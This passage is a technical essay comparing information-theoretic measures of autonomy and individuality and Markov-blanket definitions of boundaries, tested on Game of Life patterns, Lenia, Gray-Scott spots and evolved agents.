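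Any single cell of a block is an example of this fifth case. In the ensemble with a block in half the runs, a block cell's state always matches its next state, so I(S;S') is 1 bit. But a block cell that is switched off comes back, and a cell switched on in the blank spot dies, so the cell's own state doesn't affect its next state. In the Game of Life, a cell's own state matters only when exactly two of its neighbours are live, in which case the cell keeps its state. Only 28 of the 256 possible arrangements of neighbours meet this condition. The middle cell of a blinker meets it at every tick, while a block cell never does.

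The causal version does not resolve the exclusive-or case. If E is a coin flip, S' is also a coin flip whatever the experimenter does to S, so the measure is 0 bits. Holding E fixed while varying S gives 1 bit. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that in such cases neither the system nor the environment alone can be called the cause. Some later work studies the combined effect, or synergy, for its own sake. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) describes a search through all the three-node subnetworks of a gene network for programmed cell death, using this synergy to measure each subnetwork's flexibility.

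### Closure and its trivial forms

A system is informationally closed if I(E;S'|S) is zero, which means that knowing the environment's state doesn't improve a prediction of the system's next state from its current one. A system that is independent of its environment meets this condition trivially, so Bertschinger and Olbrich also defined non-trivial closure, which is I(S;S') − I(S;S'|E). In the four cases above it equals 0, 0, −1 and 1, so it is positive only in the case where S and E are always equal. Its advocates take a positive value as a sign that the system models its environment. By this standard, a single block cell models the other three cells perfectly, although its survival merely depends on them.

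The parity rule gives a stranger example. A cell's state after two ticks depends only on the four cells two places away from it in its row and column, because all other influences cancel in pairs. Viewed only at every second tick, the grid therefore consists of four interleaved sets of cells that never affect one another. Each set is informationally closed, and if the grid is infinite and its starting states are set by coin flips, each set carries forward one bit per cell. Yet nobody would call one of these sets an individual, because its cells are scattered among those of the other three.

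Closure is more promising for descriptions than for sets of cells. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) defines a coarse-grained description of a system as emergent if the description's own past predicts its future as well as the system's full past does. Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with opposite edges joined, contains only one glider. A description that records only the glider's position and which of its 16 shapes it has can take 160,000 values. Each value determines the next, so the description is closed, and if all its values are equally likely, it carries 17.3 bits from each tick to the next. A fixed square of nine cells on the same grid isn't closed, because the glider can fly into it from outside.

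However, the person who writes this description already knows what a glider is. The description also stops being closed if there is debris elsewhere on the grid, since the glider's position and shape don't determine what lies in its path.

The tests that Bertschinger and colleagues ran have the same limitation, because their measure gives the autonomy of a system whose boundary someone has already drawn. They applied it to simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and the 1974 automaton with its self-repairing ring of links. They had taken the distinction between system and environment for granted, but they report that the analysis made it seem less straightforward.

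### Three forms of individuality

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, used these quantities to build a theory of what individuals are. They wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what life there looks like, so they avoided criteria such as membranes, genes and replication. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. Individuality comes in degrees, can occur at any level from molecules to cultures, and can be nested.

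They define three forms of it and explain each using four kinds of information about S': information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, information shared by both, and complementary information, which is available only from the two together.

```
organismal   I(S;S')     =  shared + unique to the system
colonial     I(S;S'|E)   =  complementary + unique to the system
driven       I(E;S'|S)   =  complementary + unique to the environment
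```

Each of the four one-bit cases contains only one kind of information, in the order unique to the system, unique to the environment, complementary and shared. When a case mixes kinds, information theorists disagree about how to calculate the amount of each, but the three measures don't depend on which method is used.

In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer gives humans, other mammals and birds as examples of the organismal form of individuality. An ant colony or a spiderweb might be colonial, because its surroundings partly hold it together. A tornado is driven, because it disperses when the temperature and moisture change.

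Krakauer and colleagues calculated the measures for one example with two noisy units, which they labelled system and environment in advance. Three parameters control how strongly the system's next state depends on its own state, on the environment, and on the product of the two. As the product term grows, the example approaches the exclusive-or. Organismal individuality then disappears unless the system also depends strongly on its own state, and the colonial and driven forms become almost indistinguishable.

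In one setting, the system depends only on the environment, and when that dependence is very strong, it copies the environment at every tick. With a random environment, organismal individuality is 0 bits and the driven form is 1 bit. When Krakauer and colleagues made the environment keep its state about 98% of the time, the same system had 0.87 bits of organismal individuality and 0.13 bits of the driven form. They interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalised what used to flow in from outside. But the system's rule has not changed, and it still has no influence on its own next state.

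### Searching for the boundary

To find individuals, Krakauer and colleagues suggest moving variables from the environment into the system one at a time. If a new variable doesn't increase the information that the system carries forward, it doesn't belong in the system. If individuality rises and the environment's influence falls, the larger system captures more of the individual. With each move, the flow from the new variable into the old system becomes internal, and any flow from outside into the new variable now counts as environmental influence.

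The block can serve as a test, with the same ensemble as before. In the last column, an experimenter sets the system's block cells to all live or all dead with equal probability, regardless of the states of the other block cells.

```
system                          I(S;S')   I(S;S'|E)   I(E;S'|S)   S set by hand
one cell of the block              1          0           0            0
two cells                          1          0           0            0.31
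three cells                        1          0           0            1
all four cells                     1          1           0            1
the block and its dead ring        1          1           0            1
```

The organismal measure is useless here because any single cell already has the maximum value. The colonial measure does much better because it stays at zero until the last cell joins and doesn't rise afterwards, so the block is the smallest system with the highest value. The causal column reaches its maximum one cell earlier, because three live cells always restore the fourth.

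The success depends on the ensemble, as it does for complete local integration. If a distant second block is present in exactly the same runs, one block scores 0 bits on the colonial measure and only the pair scores 1 bit, but the causal measure still gives each block its own bit. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) starts from the fact that interventions can separate identical copies in this way. All these values are the same whether the two blocks are far apart or separated by one empty column, because each block survives with or without the other.

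If the two blocks appear independently, the search has the opposite problem. One block scores 1 bit and the pair scores 2 bits. Krakauer and colleagues proved that neither the organismal nor the colonial measure can fall when the system grows, so the entire grid always has the highest score. They conclude that a precise boundary requires a penalty for size. But a fixed penalty per cell would not be enough. At 0.1 bits per cell, the pair would still score higher, with 1.2 bits against 0.6 for one block.

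Trying every division is also impractical, because n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways of choosing a system and its environment. Krakauer and colleagues left finding an algorithm and choosing a time scale to future work. According to Quanta Magazine, they acknowledged that they were nowhere close to a useful algorithm. They defined three forms of individuality, but in their published example they didn't detect any individual without specifying its boundaries in advance. The palaeontologist Jennifer Hoyal Cuthill has described extinct fernlike animals in these terms, since their branching fronds preserve a record of how they grew, but she uses the theory's vocabulary more than its formulas.

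### The objection that correlation is not causation

Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, accepts that an individual propagates information but argues that the formulas don't measure this. The driven form describes a relation between the environment and the system, whereas propagation concerns the system alone. The organismal measure can be high because the environment keeps producing the same system state, as in the copying system with its 0.87 bits. Bourrat would call such a system a reconstructed entity, not an individual.

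Bourrat's replacement is the information between S' and a state of S set by an experimenter, which is essentially the 2008 causal measure. He is surprised that Krakauer and colleagues didn't use it, since some of them had helped to develop it. He also argues that the colonial measure is the best of the three, because in their simple model it equals the causal one, since conditioning on E removes the environment as a possible common cause.

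This equality fails in two of the four one-bit cases. For the exclusive-or, the colonial measure is 1 bit and the causal one is 0 bits, because the effect of S is detectable only when E is known, and the causal measure averages over E. Where S and E are always equal and S copies itself, the colonial measure is 0 bits and the causal one is 1 bit. The observations never include a case in which S varies while E stays the same, so conditioning on E can't replace an experiment that changes S alone.

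Bourrat warns that the two measures differ in more complicated models. If the system changes part of its environment, and that part then affects the system's next state, conditioning on that part removes an influence that began with the system. For example, if an animal stays warm because it built a nest, conditioning on the nest would leave out the animal's own contribution to its warmth.

Krakauer and colleagues had already acknowledged that closure doesn't require causal independence, and they present their measures as different ways of looking at individuality. The measures need only a time series, so they are useful where intervention is impossible, as with fossils. Interventions are easy in a cellular automaton, so there is little reason to rely on correlations alone.

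Bourrat also proposes a test for whether a collection of organisms has become a new individual. The collection's influence on its own future, relative to the entropy of its states, should be as high as an established individual's and should hardly vary when an experimenter changes the environment. The second condition is hard to meet. When the block is surrounded by a ring of dead cells, its influence on its next state is 1 bit. If all twelve ring cells are live, every cell of the block is dead at the next tick whatever the block's current state, so the influence is zero. By this standard, the block depends on quiet surroundings much as Krakauer's tornado depends on the weather, unless the experimenter considers only environments that are reasonably likely to occur.

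His measure doesn't solve the boundary problem, as he acknowledges, because half an organism can also score high. He suggests counting only the coarsest description at which the measure reaches its maximum. This would correctly select all four cells of the block over three, but with two independent blocks it would again select the pair. Dividing by the entropy of the system's states, as in his test for new individuals, gives the pair the same score as a single block.

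### Same behaviour, different wiring

These objections all concern which quantity to calculate. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared the candidate quantities on small simulated agents that did the same task in different ways. Each agent had up to five sensors, four hidden units and three motor units, all binary and noise-free. Both the wiring and the function of each unit evolved.

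The agents had to follow a path on which symbols indicated left and right turns. In the easiest task, the symbols had fixed meanings. The other two tasks used two and four symbols, whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent could do well by working out the code and remembering it. Albantakis ran 50 evolutions for each task and analysed only the agents that completed every path, which left 50, 31 and 16 agents. Some had hidden units connected in loops, and others passed signals in one direction only, apart from units that fed back to themselves.

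She used the sensors in place of the environment, and went back four time steps when conditioning on them.

| Measure | What it followed across the 97 agents |
|---|---|
| Autonomy given the sensors' past | The task: about 0 bits with fixed symbols, about 1 bit with changing ones, and little variation within a task |
| The same quantity with states set by hand | Both: higher with changing symbols, but with wide variation within each task |
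| Information between successive states of the system | Both: different for each task, and highest in agents with loops |
| Information flow from the sensors, and non-trivial closure | Neither very much: small differences between tasks |
| Total correlation between units | Mainly wiring: higher in agents with more units in loops |
| Φ, from integrated information theory | Wiring: zero by definition without loops between units |
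| Hidden units' share in causing movements | Internal strategy: wide variation within every task |

The 1 bit of autonomy in the harder tasks probably comes from remembering what the symbols mean. Albantakis thinks it might vanish, like the bit stored for ten ticks, if the calculation included more of the sensors' past. She argues that such memory shouldn't be discounted altogether, because it frees an agent from its immediate surroundings.

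The information shared between successive states correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the entropy of the agents' states. This is expected in agents without noise, where a larger repertoire of states largely translates into more information carried forward. The measure of the hidden units' share in causing movements did not correlate with any other autonomy measure, so a high value on one kind of autonomy does not guarantee a high value on another.

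It is disputable whether autonomy should depend on wiring. Two agents that respond identically to every sequence of inputs could score very differently on the causal measures, and one might object that this difference can't affect what the agents do. Albantakis replies that autonomy concerns where behaviour comes from, which we often can't determine by watching the behaviour. The fifth one-bit case supports her, since only an intervention distinguishes a system that keeps its own state from one that copies its environment. But intervening on S changes what that system does, so the case is a better argument for using interventions than for preferring particular wiring.

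She also points out that closure measures can give similar results for one unified system and for two independent modules treated as one. The two independent blocks raise the same difficulty.

The boundaries of her agents were known because their designer had specified which units were sensors, hidden units and motors. The agents also had different wiring, so the structural measures could detect differences between them. The Game of Life has neither known boundaries nor differences in wiring. Its largest group of cells connected in loops is the whole grid, whether or not the grid contains a glider.

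## Boundaries as Markov blankets

The autonomy measures describe a system whose boundary someone has already drawn. A Markov blanket defines the boundary itself, as a set of variables whose values, once known, make everything inside statistically independent of everything outside. Some researchers use Markov blankets to define what an individual is.

### Screening in a chain of three variables

Suppose X is a coin flip, Y copies X correctly nine times in ten, and Z copies Y just as reliably. X and Z then agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. But someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X, so Y is a Markov blanket between them:

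```
p(x, z | y) = p(x | y) p(z | y)      or, equivalently,      I(X;Z|Y) = 0
```

Which variables belong to a Markov blanket depends on the direction of influence. If X and Z are independent coin flips and Y is their exclusive-or, knowing Y makes X and Z dependent. Statisticians call such a Y a collider. In a network of influences, the blanket of a group of variables therefore contains the group's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of this kind.

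### Friston's claim and the primordial soup

The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a general theory of living things on this idea. In *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013), he divided a blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. He argued that any noisy system with a blanket and stable long-run averages will appear to preserve its own structure. Its internal states will also look as if they were inferring what lies outside, because they behave as if they were minimising free energy, an upper bound on how improbable the system's states are. Friston thought blankets were almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances.

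Later work defined things by their blankets. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) do so "stipulatively" in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. *Multiscale integration* describes blankets as a principled account of what is and isn't a system, and *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* calls them "synonymous with existence" in a world where signals depend on distance.

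Friston's 2013 demonstration simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, comparable to large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three internal quantities that vary chaotically. Subsystems repel one another strongly at short range and attract one another weakly if their internal quantities are similar. They affect one another's internal quantities only within a distance of 1, and a randomly chosen third of them cannot affect the others' internal quantities at all. Another force pulls all the subsystems towards the centre.

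After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston computed a blanket from the record of which subsystems had influenced which:

1. A matrix A has an entry for each pair in which one subsystem influenced the other at any time in the last 256 seconds.
2. The matrix B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA then links each subsystem to its effects, its causes and the other causes of its effects.
3. The principal eigenvector of B scores how strongly each subsystem belongs to the most interconnected cluster. The eight with the highest scores are the inside.
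4. Every other subsystem that B links to those eight belongs to the blanket.

The eight internal subsystems sat close together, surrounded by the blanket, with 82 external subsystems outside it. Internal activity predicted the motion of some external subsystems, and for five of them the prediction was better than any in a control analysis with the external motion reversed in time. When Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems from influencing their neighbours' internal quantities, the structure fell apart within 512 seconds.

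The lesions are good evidence that the cluster depends on its own interactions. The evidence for the blanket is weaker, because Friston derived it from the couplings and did not test whether inside and outside were independent once the blanket was known. He also set the number of internal subsystems to eight, so the procedure would find eight even in a formless gas.

### The glider's ring over one tick and two

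Beer takes the ring of 17 dead cells around a glider as its boundary, and for one tick this ring functions as a Markov blanket. The current states of the 22 cells in the glider and its ring are enough to predict the next states of the five live cells, whatever the rest of the grid contains.

But the prediction concerns five places on the grid, and the glider is about to leave two of them. The map below shows which cells at tick 0 determine where its live cells will be at ticks 1 and 2. O is a live cell and r is a ring cell. Cells marked 1 also matter for tick 1, and cells marked 1 or 2 also matter for tick 2.

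```
. . r r r 2 2
2 1 r O r r 2
2 r r r O r 2
2 r O O O r 2
2 r r r r r 2
2 2 1 1 1 2 2
. 2 2 2 2 2 2
```

The two births at tick 1 happen in the ring and depend on four cells beyond it. At tick 2, the live cells depend on 46 cells, 24 of which are beyond the ring.

The ring also changes its membership. At each of these ticks, some cells leave the group of 22 and others join, and from tick 16 onwards the glider and its ring share no cell with the original group. By then, a blanket made of 17 fixed cells still mediates every influence on the five cells inside it, but those five cells are empty.

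### Influence and independence are separate conditions

Friston's argument relies on two conditions. Sparse coupling means that the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket. Conditional independence means that they are statistically independent once the state of the blanket is known. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different publications had used one or the other as the definition of a blanket. They also constructed linear systems showing that neither condition implies the other.

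A cell can separate its neighbours causally without being a Markov blanket between them. Suppose each cell in a row starts live or dead by a coin flip, and is live at the next tick if it or either neighbour is live now. In any three adjacent cells, the left one can influence the right one only through the middle one. After one tick, if the middle cell is live, the left cell is dead in one case out of 14, and so is the right cell. If the outer cells were independent given the state of the middle cell, both would be dead in one case out of 196. But they are never both dead, because that would require five dead cells in a row at the start, and the middle cell would then be dead too. The outer cells both depend on the middle cell's previous state, which can't always be recovered from its present state.

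Biehl and colleagues also showed with a counterexample that the 2013 lemma connecting internal states with free energy can fail even when both conditions are met. They added that these problems don't rule out the general ideas behind the principle.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of the observations were correct but that none refuted the principle. They agreed that neither condition implies the other, and acknowledged that early versions had not explicitly stated the restriction to sparsely coupled systems. They wrote that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. This answers the logical objection but gives up the 2013 claim that short-range forces produce blankets almost automatically.

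In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how widely the restricted version holds in about the simplest systems to which it could apply, linear ones with noise and weak coupling. The dependence that remains between inside and outside, given the boundary, is proportional to the square of the coupling strength, so a blanket exists approximately when the coupling is very weak. It exists more exactly only for special arrangements, such as a loop in which influence runs in one direction.

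The principle also restricts the circulating flows that keep a system out of equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues showed that this restriction forces the interactions between inside, blanket and outside to be symmetric, but organisms and their environments affect each other very asymmetrically. The researchers doubted that nonlinear systems would fit the principle better.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about a central quantity, but disputed how Aguilera and colleagues had treated free energy and its minima. The theory's defenders have since changed the definition of a blanket. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, grant that sparse coupling does not generally produce a steady state with a blanket, and instead define a blanket by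 independence between whole histories. They argue that if the blanket's complete history is known, the inside and outside are two separate systems driven by the same known signal.

In the Game of Life, the inside and outside of a ring around a glider can be dependent even given the ring's complete history. The dead cell under the middle of the glider's bottom row touches three cells inside the ring and three outside. If it comes alive while its two neighbours in the ring are dead, exactly three of those six cells were live, so the states of the inner three determine how many of the outer three were live, and the ring cell is a collider. Adding the next layer of 24 cells removes this dependence because it includes the outer three. If independent coin flips set the grid's starting state, the five cells inside this 41-cell band are independent of everything outside it, given the band's history,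 whether or not they ever hold a glider.

### More blankets than individuals

A single cell at a single tick also has a blanket. In the Game of Life, this blanket contains 42 cells: the nine that determine the cell's state, the nine it influences at the next tick, and the 24 others that influence those nine. The list depends only on which cells are neighbours, so it is the same for a cell in a glider and a cell in an empty grid. Beck and Ramstead make the same point about any medium with local connections and conclude that the definition is too broad to be useful on its own.

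Friston had raised the question in 2013. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells, and he thought there were probably uncountably many blankets in the universe. He conjectured that the blankets of living things are the ones with the lowest entropy, because a membrane changes slowly compared with what it separates. But low entropy doesn't distinguish a glider from blank space. The ring of cells that moves with a glider is dead at every tick by definition, so it has zero entropy, but so does a ring around any permanently blank square. Friston noted that a petrified stone also has low entropy, and suggested that living systems must also move among a limited set of states.

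Other authors require the members of a blanket to stay the same over time. Beck and Ramstead object that this requirement is too strict and too loose. It excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, because the flame keeps moving into new material, and it admits any stretch of the fuse, burning or not. Similarly, it would exclude the glider and admit a square of blank grid.

A region can also lack a statistical blanket when it is causally completely separate from the rest of the grid. In the ensemble where two distant blocks are either both present or both absent, the ring around one block is dead in every run, so conditioning on it leaves the full bit of mutual information between the inside of the ring and the rest of the grid. Changing one block would not affect the other, which is why Doubrovinski tests separation by intervention.

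Beck and Ramstead add a principle of parsimony, choosing from the many possible blankets those that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. They claim that labelling the resulting objects helps with prediction and compression, not that the objects have any metaphysical significance. The blanket restricts the form that a description may take, but the choice among descriptions depends mostly on parsimony.

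### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

Their algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles. For a single object, it assumes three hidden variables, each a short list of numbers, that summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the object (z). Every element has a label at every time step, and the label determines which hidden variable drives the element's measurements:

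```
hidden variables:   (s, b, z) at t+1  =  A · (s, b, z) at t  +  constant  +  noise
labels:             label of element i at t+1  depends on its label at t
measurements:       element i at t  =  linear function of s, b or z, chosen by its label  +  noise

allowed influences       s   b   z
                    s    x   x   0
                    b    x   x   x
                    z    0   x   x
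```

The two zeros in the matrix A form the blanket by stopping the object and the environment from affecting each other directly. The same zeros apply to label changes, so an element can't go from environment to object without first being labelled boundary. Because labels can change, an object can travel through a medium or exchange material with its surroundings. A label can also have several "roles", each with its own linear function, so burned and unburned fuse can both count as environment.

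The algorithm is not given the labels. It alternates between estimating them from the current hidden variables and estimating the hidden variables from the current labels, updating the parameters as it goes. Beck and Ramstead tested it on four simulations. For each one, they ran the algorithm at least ten times, with 50 rounds per run, and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

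In Newton's cradle, five hanging balls pass momentum along the row. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary balls as the environment. No ball was labelled as boundary except briefly during collisions. In the next most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

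For the burning fuse, the data were the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along its length. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and it followed one flame until it went out. In some runs it labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but those runs had lower scores. The flame result matters because Friston had written in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket.

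For the Lorenz attractor, the only element was a point moving chaotically around two loops. The algorithm labelled the point as object near one loop, environment near the other and boundary in between. These labels divide the point's history into phases rather than separating a thing from its surroundings.

In Particle Lenia, a relative of Lenia, particles attract and repel one another. A random soup of them forms a cell-like cluster with a nucleus and a membrane, which later grows rotating appendages. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disordered state, the simple membrane, the membrane with appendages, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

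The modeller therefore sets the maximum number of objects, and the preference for simple descriptions can leave some unused. The five objects in the Particle Lenia run include two stages of one membrane and two stages of one nucleus, but not the cell as a whole, so they aren't five individuals. The labels sort particles by their current behaviour, so an individual that changes its behaviour becomes a different object. This fits poorly with the requirement that an individual remain the same one as it develops.

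Beck and Ramstead did not test their algorithm on the Game of Life, where a dead cell in the ring looks the same as a dead cell anywhere else. If the algorithm learned to label live cells as object and dead cells as environment, the ban on switching directly between those labels would force a boundary label only on cells that are about to be born or have just died. Most of the ring would then probably be labeled environment.

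They also acknowledge that the method is unreliable for prediction. Its dynamics are linear, so it models every nonlinear effect as noise, and without new data the labels drift towards a uniform distribution. But it needs only time series, so in principle it could also run on the internal variables of a trained network.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) considers using the algorithm for product design, with the surface of a cup as the blanket. It describes the method as fully unsupervised, meaning that the algorithm finds the blanket the data support most strongly, without guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

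### A test on chemical spots

In the Gray-Scott model, two chemicals react and spread across a surface, and under some conditions they form spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested whether these spots have blankets by comparing the average concentration in a spot's core with the average in a ring just outside it, across about 96,000 observations. Without conditioning on anything, the mutual information between the two averages was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

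Pearson's candidate blanket was the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge. Conditioning on it raised the dependence by 73%, to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side, so it is a collider, like the glider's ring cell. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge lowered the dependence by only about a fifth.

Pearson then widened the blanket into a band of the surrounding field and measured the dependence between the core and the region beyond the band. The control was the same test on equal-sized disks placed where there was no spot.

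| Width of the band, in pixels | 0 (flow across the edge only) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots, in nats | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Dependence for empty disks, in nats | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

Values at or below zero are estimation noise. A band about as wide as a spot's radius, roughly 21 pixels, screens the spot from what lies beyond. But empty disks also pass the test, and with a thinner band, so the screening is a property of the field rather than of spots in particular.

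The test covers only one set of conditions, in a model without noise, whereas Friston's theory assumes noise. It also compares averages at a single instant. Using averages is less of a problem for the negative result, because with the regions fixed, the full concentrations must share at least as much information as their averages do. The only difference specific to the spots is that their dependence reaches about 8 pixels further than that of the empty disks. This difference can't be used to find spots without a prior criterion, because Pearson located them with a concentration threshold before measuring anything.

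## Counting individuals and following them through copying and division

Most of the criteria so far apply to one candidate at a time. Counting the individuals in a run also requires a rule for where one object stops and the next begins. If objects copy themselves, divide or merge, counting them also requires a rule for which later object continues which earlier one.

### One object or two

People who collect Game of Life patterns have worked on the counting problem for the simplest objects, patterns that never change, which they call still lifes. They call a group of live cells that touch along edges or at corners an island. Counting still lifes requires some restriction, because two blocks are stable at any distance from each other and would otherwise give infinitely many still lifes with eight cells.

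The restriction in LifeWiki's *Still life* concerns whether the islands are stable without one another. A still life is strict if it has only one island, or if removing some of its islands would make the rest change. The aircraft carrier, which *Life Lexicon* lists as the smallest still life with more than one island, is strict:

```
OO..
O..O
..OO
```

Each island is an L of three cells. An L on its own turns into a block, because the dead cell in its corner has three live neighbours. Here that dead cell also touches the other island, so it has four live neighbours and stays dead.

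Two blocks with one empty column between them are each stable alone, and together they form a pseudo still life. The two dead cells between the blocks have four live neighbours each, so they stay dead from overcrowding. If either block were missing, they would have only two and stay dead from a lack of neighbours. LifeWiki's definition requires at least one dead cell of this sort. Two blocks with two empty columns between them have none, so they count as two objects, called a constellation. If one block of the original pair moves down a row, two cells in the gap have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, so the pattern is no longer stable.

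The test is to remove part of the pattern and see whether the rest stays as it was. It shows that the aircraft carrier is one object and that each of the two blocks is stable without the other. Whether to list the pair as one pseudo still life or as two blocks remains a convention, but the choice greatly affects the totals for larger patterns. There are nine strict still lifes and one pseudo still life (the pair of blocks) with eight live cells, compared with about 35 billion strict and 41 billion pseudo still lifes with 34 live cells.

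Matthew Cook proved that a program can decide efficiently whether a still life splits into two smaller ones. He translated the pattern into a network like a railway with switches, where a train that enters a junction from one side must leave by the other. The pattern splits in two exactly when the network contains a closed route that obeys this rule.

According to Gabriel Nivasch's *still lifes*, Cook pointed out in 1998 that some patterns split into three stable parts but not two, and others into four but not fewer. No pattern needs more than four groups. Parts that don't interact can go into the same group, so grouping the parts is like colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ, and four colours are always enough.

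In 2001, Nivasch found still lifes of 32 and 34 cells that can be split into three or more stable parts but not into two. Both would count as single, genuine still lifes under the definition on his page, which mentions only two-way splits. Life Lexicon's *Quad pseudo* entry classes them as pseudo still lifes by convention. Complete local integration has the same weakness when a program checks only two-way splits.

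### A census of settled grids

Adam Goucher's program apgsearch dates from 2014. According to *Life Lexicon*, it runs thousands or millions of random starting grids until they settle, counts the objects left behind, and reports the totals to an online database called Catagolue. Objects are much easier to separate once the grid has settled, because most of the debris that would blur their edges is gone.

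Names in the census format encode an object's type, its size and its shape. LifeWiki lists a pseudo still life called xs12_6606996, for example. The letters "xs" mark a still life, 12 is the number of live cells, and each remaining digit gives one column in binary, so that 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001:

```
6 6 0 6 9 9 6

. . . . O O .
O O . O . . O
O O . O . . O
. . . . O O .
```

This is a block next to a pond (a ring of eight cells), with one empty column between them. The format can describe any group of cells, so the name alone doesn't show whether the group is one object or two. A program has to decide that before it assigns a name.

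Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, used apgsearch to study starting patterns that evolved by competing in a two-player version of the game. Their fitness correlated strongly with the number and variety of still lifes, oscillators (patterns that repeat in place) and spaceships (patterns that move, like the glider) that they produced. Turney compares these objects to the cells of a multicellular organism and calls them autopoietic, although readers of The Observer disagreed about whether even a block is autopoietic. The apgsearch census records only what remains at the end of a run, so it can't show whether a glider in the final grid is the same one that existed a thousand ticks earlier.

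### Finding creatures in Lenia

A census of the Game of Life can identify a settled object by its exact shape. Matching is much harder in Lenia, where soft-edged patterns vary continuously. Researchers often call the localised patterns solitons. Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, still list as open questions what counts as a soliton and how to detect one automatically.

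Hudcová and colleagues' own method classifies rules. In Lenia, a cell's value rises when the weighted average of its neighbourhood is close to a number μ and falls when it is far from μ. A second number, σ, sets how close it must be. For each choice of μ and σ, they took a grid of 100 by 100 cells and filled random polygons of nine sizes with noise. They ran 64 starting states for each size, each for up to about 7,000 steps.

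They called a run stable if it entered a loop, which includes runs in which everything dies. They called it metastable if it never repeated but its centre of mass settled down, which typically happens when activity spreads over the whole grid. All other runs stayed unclassified. The rules then fell into four classes:

- Every starting state leads to a stable run.
- Every starting state leads to a metastable run.
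- Small patches of noise lead to stable runs and large patches to metastable ones.
- The same change occurs as the patches grow, and moving solitons appear around the point of change.

After analysing more than 100,000 rules, Hudcová and colleagues found that unclassified runs corresponded closely to moving solitons. This also led them to new families of solitons at values of μ and σ where researchers had believed there were none. However, the method detects solitons only indirectly, through movement that keeps the centre of mass from settling. It indicates that a run probably contains a soliton, but does not outline or count them. It would classify a soliton that stays in place and repeats itself as stable, the same as an empty grid.

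Another approach is to change the rule so that almost every pattern is localised. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) treats a cell's value as an amount of matter, which can move but never appears or disappears. The quantity that makes cells grow in Lenia instead attracts matter, which spreads out again wherever it becomes too dense. Plantec and colleagues ran both systems with the same 105 random sets of parameters. Lenia mostly produced patterns that vanished or spread across the grid, while Flow-Lenia mostly produced localised ones.

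Matter can also carry the parameters of its own rule, so creatures with different rules can share a grid. When matter from two creatures arrives in the same cell, the cell takes one of the two parameter sets at random, with better odds for the set that arrives with more matter. A creature can therefore convert another creature's matter to its own rule. Plantec and colleagues started simulations with 64 random creatures, ran them for 500,000 steps, and mutated the parameters in small patches at random times. Plots of the parameter sets over time formed branching trees. The number of coexisting sets rose less than proportionally with the mutation rate, which Plantec and colleagues take as a sign of competition.

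To measure evolution, Plantec and colleagues treat each parameter set as a species and add up its mass over the time it exists. This tracks descent but doesn't count individuals, because ten separate creatures with identical parameters count as one species, and any difference in parameters makes a new one. They also often saw stable creatures made of matter with different parameters. They conclude that both species and individuals need better definitions, and suggest trying Krakauer's measure of individuality to define individuals.

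Vision-language models represent images and text in the same mathematical space, so they can be used to search for patterns that match a description. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) used one to find Lenia parameters that produce images similar to a description such as "a caterpillar". They gave the resulting video to a second model, Google's Gemma-3, to generate the next description, and repeated the process for eight rounds.

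The score applies to the whole image, so you can't tell from a high score whether the grid contains one caterpillar-like creature or three. Baid and colleagues also drew "trees of life", but their branches are alternative descriptions proposed by the model. Each round optimises the parameters again and starts a new simulation, so the creatures in one round don't descend from those in the previous one. In one run, the glider found in the first round was missing from the second.

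### Why copies need interventions

Labels in Flow-Lenia travel with matter, so when a creature divides, both halves carry the same label. Doubrovinski starts from the more general problem that exact copies have the same contents, so only interventions can tell them apart. The same problem arose with the two distant blocks.

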